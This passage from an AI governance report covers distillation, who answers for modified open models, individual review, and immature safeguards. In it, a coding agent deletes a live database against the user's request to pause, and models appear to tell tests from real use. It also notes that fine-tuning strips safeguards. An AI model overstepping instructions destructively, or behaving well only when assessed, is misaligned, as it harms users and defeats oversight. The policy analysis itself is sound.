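Even if a company never publishes its model's weights, others can copy part of what they contain through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them to make 10,750 bilingual examples, and used these to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

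Distillation is a serious problem for compute thresholds because a developer can train a student model on a teacher model's answers without repeating the teacher's training. Under the European guidelines, the developer counts the computation used to generate private training answers, including discarded answers, but not the computation used to train the teacher model.

Suppose a teacher model with a trillion parameters, trained with 10²⁶ operations, generates 100 billion tokens of answers. At about two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2 × 10²³ operations. The student model has 30 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The total of 2.9 × 10²⁴ is less than a third of the European threshold. Including the teacher's training would bring the total to more than ten times the threshold.

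*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that training thresholds work only if models trained below them remain harmless. It isn't clear how much distillation has already weakened that condition. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Better training methods also bring capable models below the threshold, so a regulator doesn't need to settle this dispute.

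Distillation still takes considerable computing power, and it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. But a student model that learns only some of the skills is still dangerous if a dangerous skill is among them. The teacher model's filters also limit what the student learns, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon provides no examples to copy. This protection is weaker for hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

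A capability threshold avoids most of the problem because testers assess what the student model can do, however it learned. The European Commission's power to designate models below its compute threshold also helps. Distillation is therefore a strong argument against relying on compute alone, but a much weaker one against having tiers.

### Who answers for a modified model?

Casper and colleagues observe that open models often pass through many stages of modification, sometimes in several countries, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable. Suppose a developer publishes a model, a second company fine-tunes it for customer service, and a third connects it to a shop's payment system. The model then sends customers' money to the wrong accounts. An MLPS inspector would look for the operator who filed the system, but the shop operates a product that three other companies made.

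Under the European rule, a modifier takes on a provider's duties after using a third of the original training compute. Such companies will seldom reach that threshold, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as support for innovation. It also says that the provider of a model with systemic risk keeps the full set of duties even if the model is open source. The original developer therefore remains responsible for a model that it can no longer monitor or repair.

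Some people who modify models intend harm. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Others weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, so the customer service company might remove a safeguard without knowing.

MLPS has a workable way to divide responsibility in cloud computing, giving the provider and its customer duties for the parts they each control. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends the same principle for AI and describes a case where it fits well. In July 2025 an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database, although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. The platform then separated development databases from live ones. It could fix the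 problem because it controlled what the agent could reach, regardless of who had built the model.

If duties follow control, the division depends on whether the developer hosts the model or publishes it.

| Task | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Developer | Developer |
| Blocking harmful requests and watching for misuse | Developer | Whoever runs the copy, if they choose to |
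| Limiting an agent's tools and permissions | The company that builds the product | The company that builds the product |
| Repairing a fault in the model | Developer, for all customers at once | Developer can offer a new version; each user decides whether to install it |
| Withdrawing the model | Developer | Nobody |

The cloud approach works for hosted AI models. It works less well for models with published weights, because a cloud provider keeps running its servers and can suspend a customer, while a developer that has published a model's weights no longer has control over them.

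Regulators could still do more about modifiers. The European Commission uses its compute limit only as an indication of whether someone has significantly changed a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could apply that test directly to anyone who distributes a version without its safeguards, however little computation they used. Anonymous modifiers would often escape, but websites that host models could take down their versions, which would make those versions harder to find.

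Few governments are ready for this work. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries the World Internet Conference assessed had fairly stable arrangements for a group of tasks that includes supply chain security and oversight of open-source AI.

### Few models, many versions

The US State Department alone listed 396 reportable computer systems in 2017. The technology site The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with enough computation to count as general-purpose under the European guidelines, and another 126 that might qualify. The threshold for general-purpose models is 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk, so there must be far fewer frontier models.

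Coarse levels make sense when an authority has too many systems to examine one by one. There are few enough frontier models that a regulator could study each one and choose safeguards to suit it. If developers released 30 frontier models a year and ten specialists spent six weeks on each, the work would take 1,800 person-weeks, or about 40 full-time staff. Examining the State Department's 396 systems in the same depth would take more than 500 staff. China already treats its Level 5 systems individually.

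Individual review would also let examiners look beyond test scores. Frontier models can increasingly tell a test from real use, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge in the framework that Z.AI helped to write, so good behaviour during an assessment is weaker evidence for a model than for a server. Examiners could study the developer's training records and any incidents from real use, though they would have far less information about incidents for a model whose weights are public.

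However, the number of frontier models may not stay small. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the state of the art, which would include the leading open models. Each of those can have many modified versions, and closed models also change often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

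Individual review also gives officials a lot of discretion, as vendors found under the Orange Book and Anthropic found when the government took Fable 5 offline. Fixed tiers limit such arbitrary treatment because a company can read the rule and check whether officials followed it.

A sensible compromise is to use a threshold to choose which models to examine, then set most safeguards by individual review under written criteria. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that tying thresholds to the largest training runs may keep the number of regulated models manageable. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute thresholds as a useful first screen, but not as a way to govern what happens after training. Examiners would also have to review some models below the threshold, or they would miss capable models trained with little compute.

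### Safeguards that don't exist yet

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) counted about 1,000 detailed controls in NIST's catalogue and found no equivalent for AI. Many of NIST's controls counter attacks that defenders have seen for years, so an agency can look up well-tested ways to protect accounts. A regulator could easily write "safeguards must survive modification" into the top tier for open models, but no developer yet knows how to meet it reliably.

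Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open models safer. One promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In some studies this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. One filtering system used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. But another team's filtering didn't work on gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues point out that filtering also can't stop a user from giving the model the missing information later. And it may be poorly suited to preventing hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

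Another method, unlearning, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have defeated leading versions of it by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. A developer could therefore install the best available safeguard and honestly report that it works, yet someone else could undo it within hours.

It is also unclear what an assessor should measure. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and officials treat AI evaluations as if they were technical standards. A standard is a method that experts have agreed on, usually through a recognised body. AI companies design many of the evaluations and also use them to market their products. A tier that depends on such a test may look as settled as a NIST baseline even though experts have reached no comparable agreement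 on the test.

The Orange Book addressed a similar gap when it set requirements for A1, a class that hardly any machine could meet. Waiting for mature technology would have left the government with no common way to compare the machines it was already buying.

The Orange Book drew on a mathematical model of secrecy and experience from earlier government-funded projects. AI developers have no comparable definition of a safe answer, because whether an answer is safe often depends on who is asking. An early list of required AI safeguards is therefore more likely to be wrong than the Orange Book was, and a regulator should expect to replace much of it.

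The military's handling of missing technology is more useful. When no class of machine in the 1985 table was adequate, a site had to separate the data or restrict the users. Similarly, an AI developer whose safeguards would fail if it published a model's weights can keep the weights on its own servers, where users can't switch off its filters and the developer can still withdraw the model.
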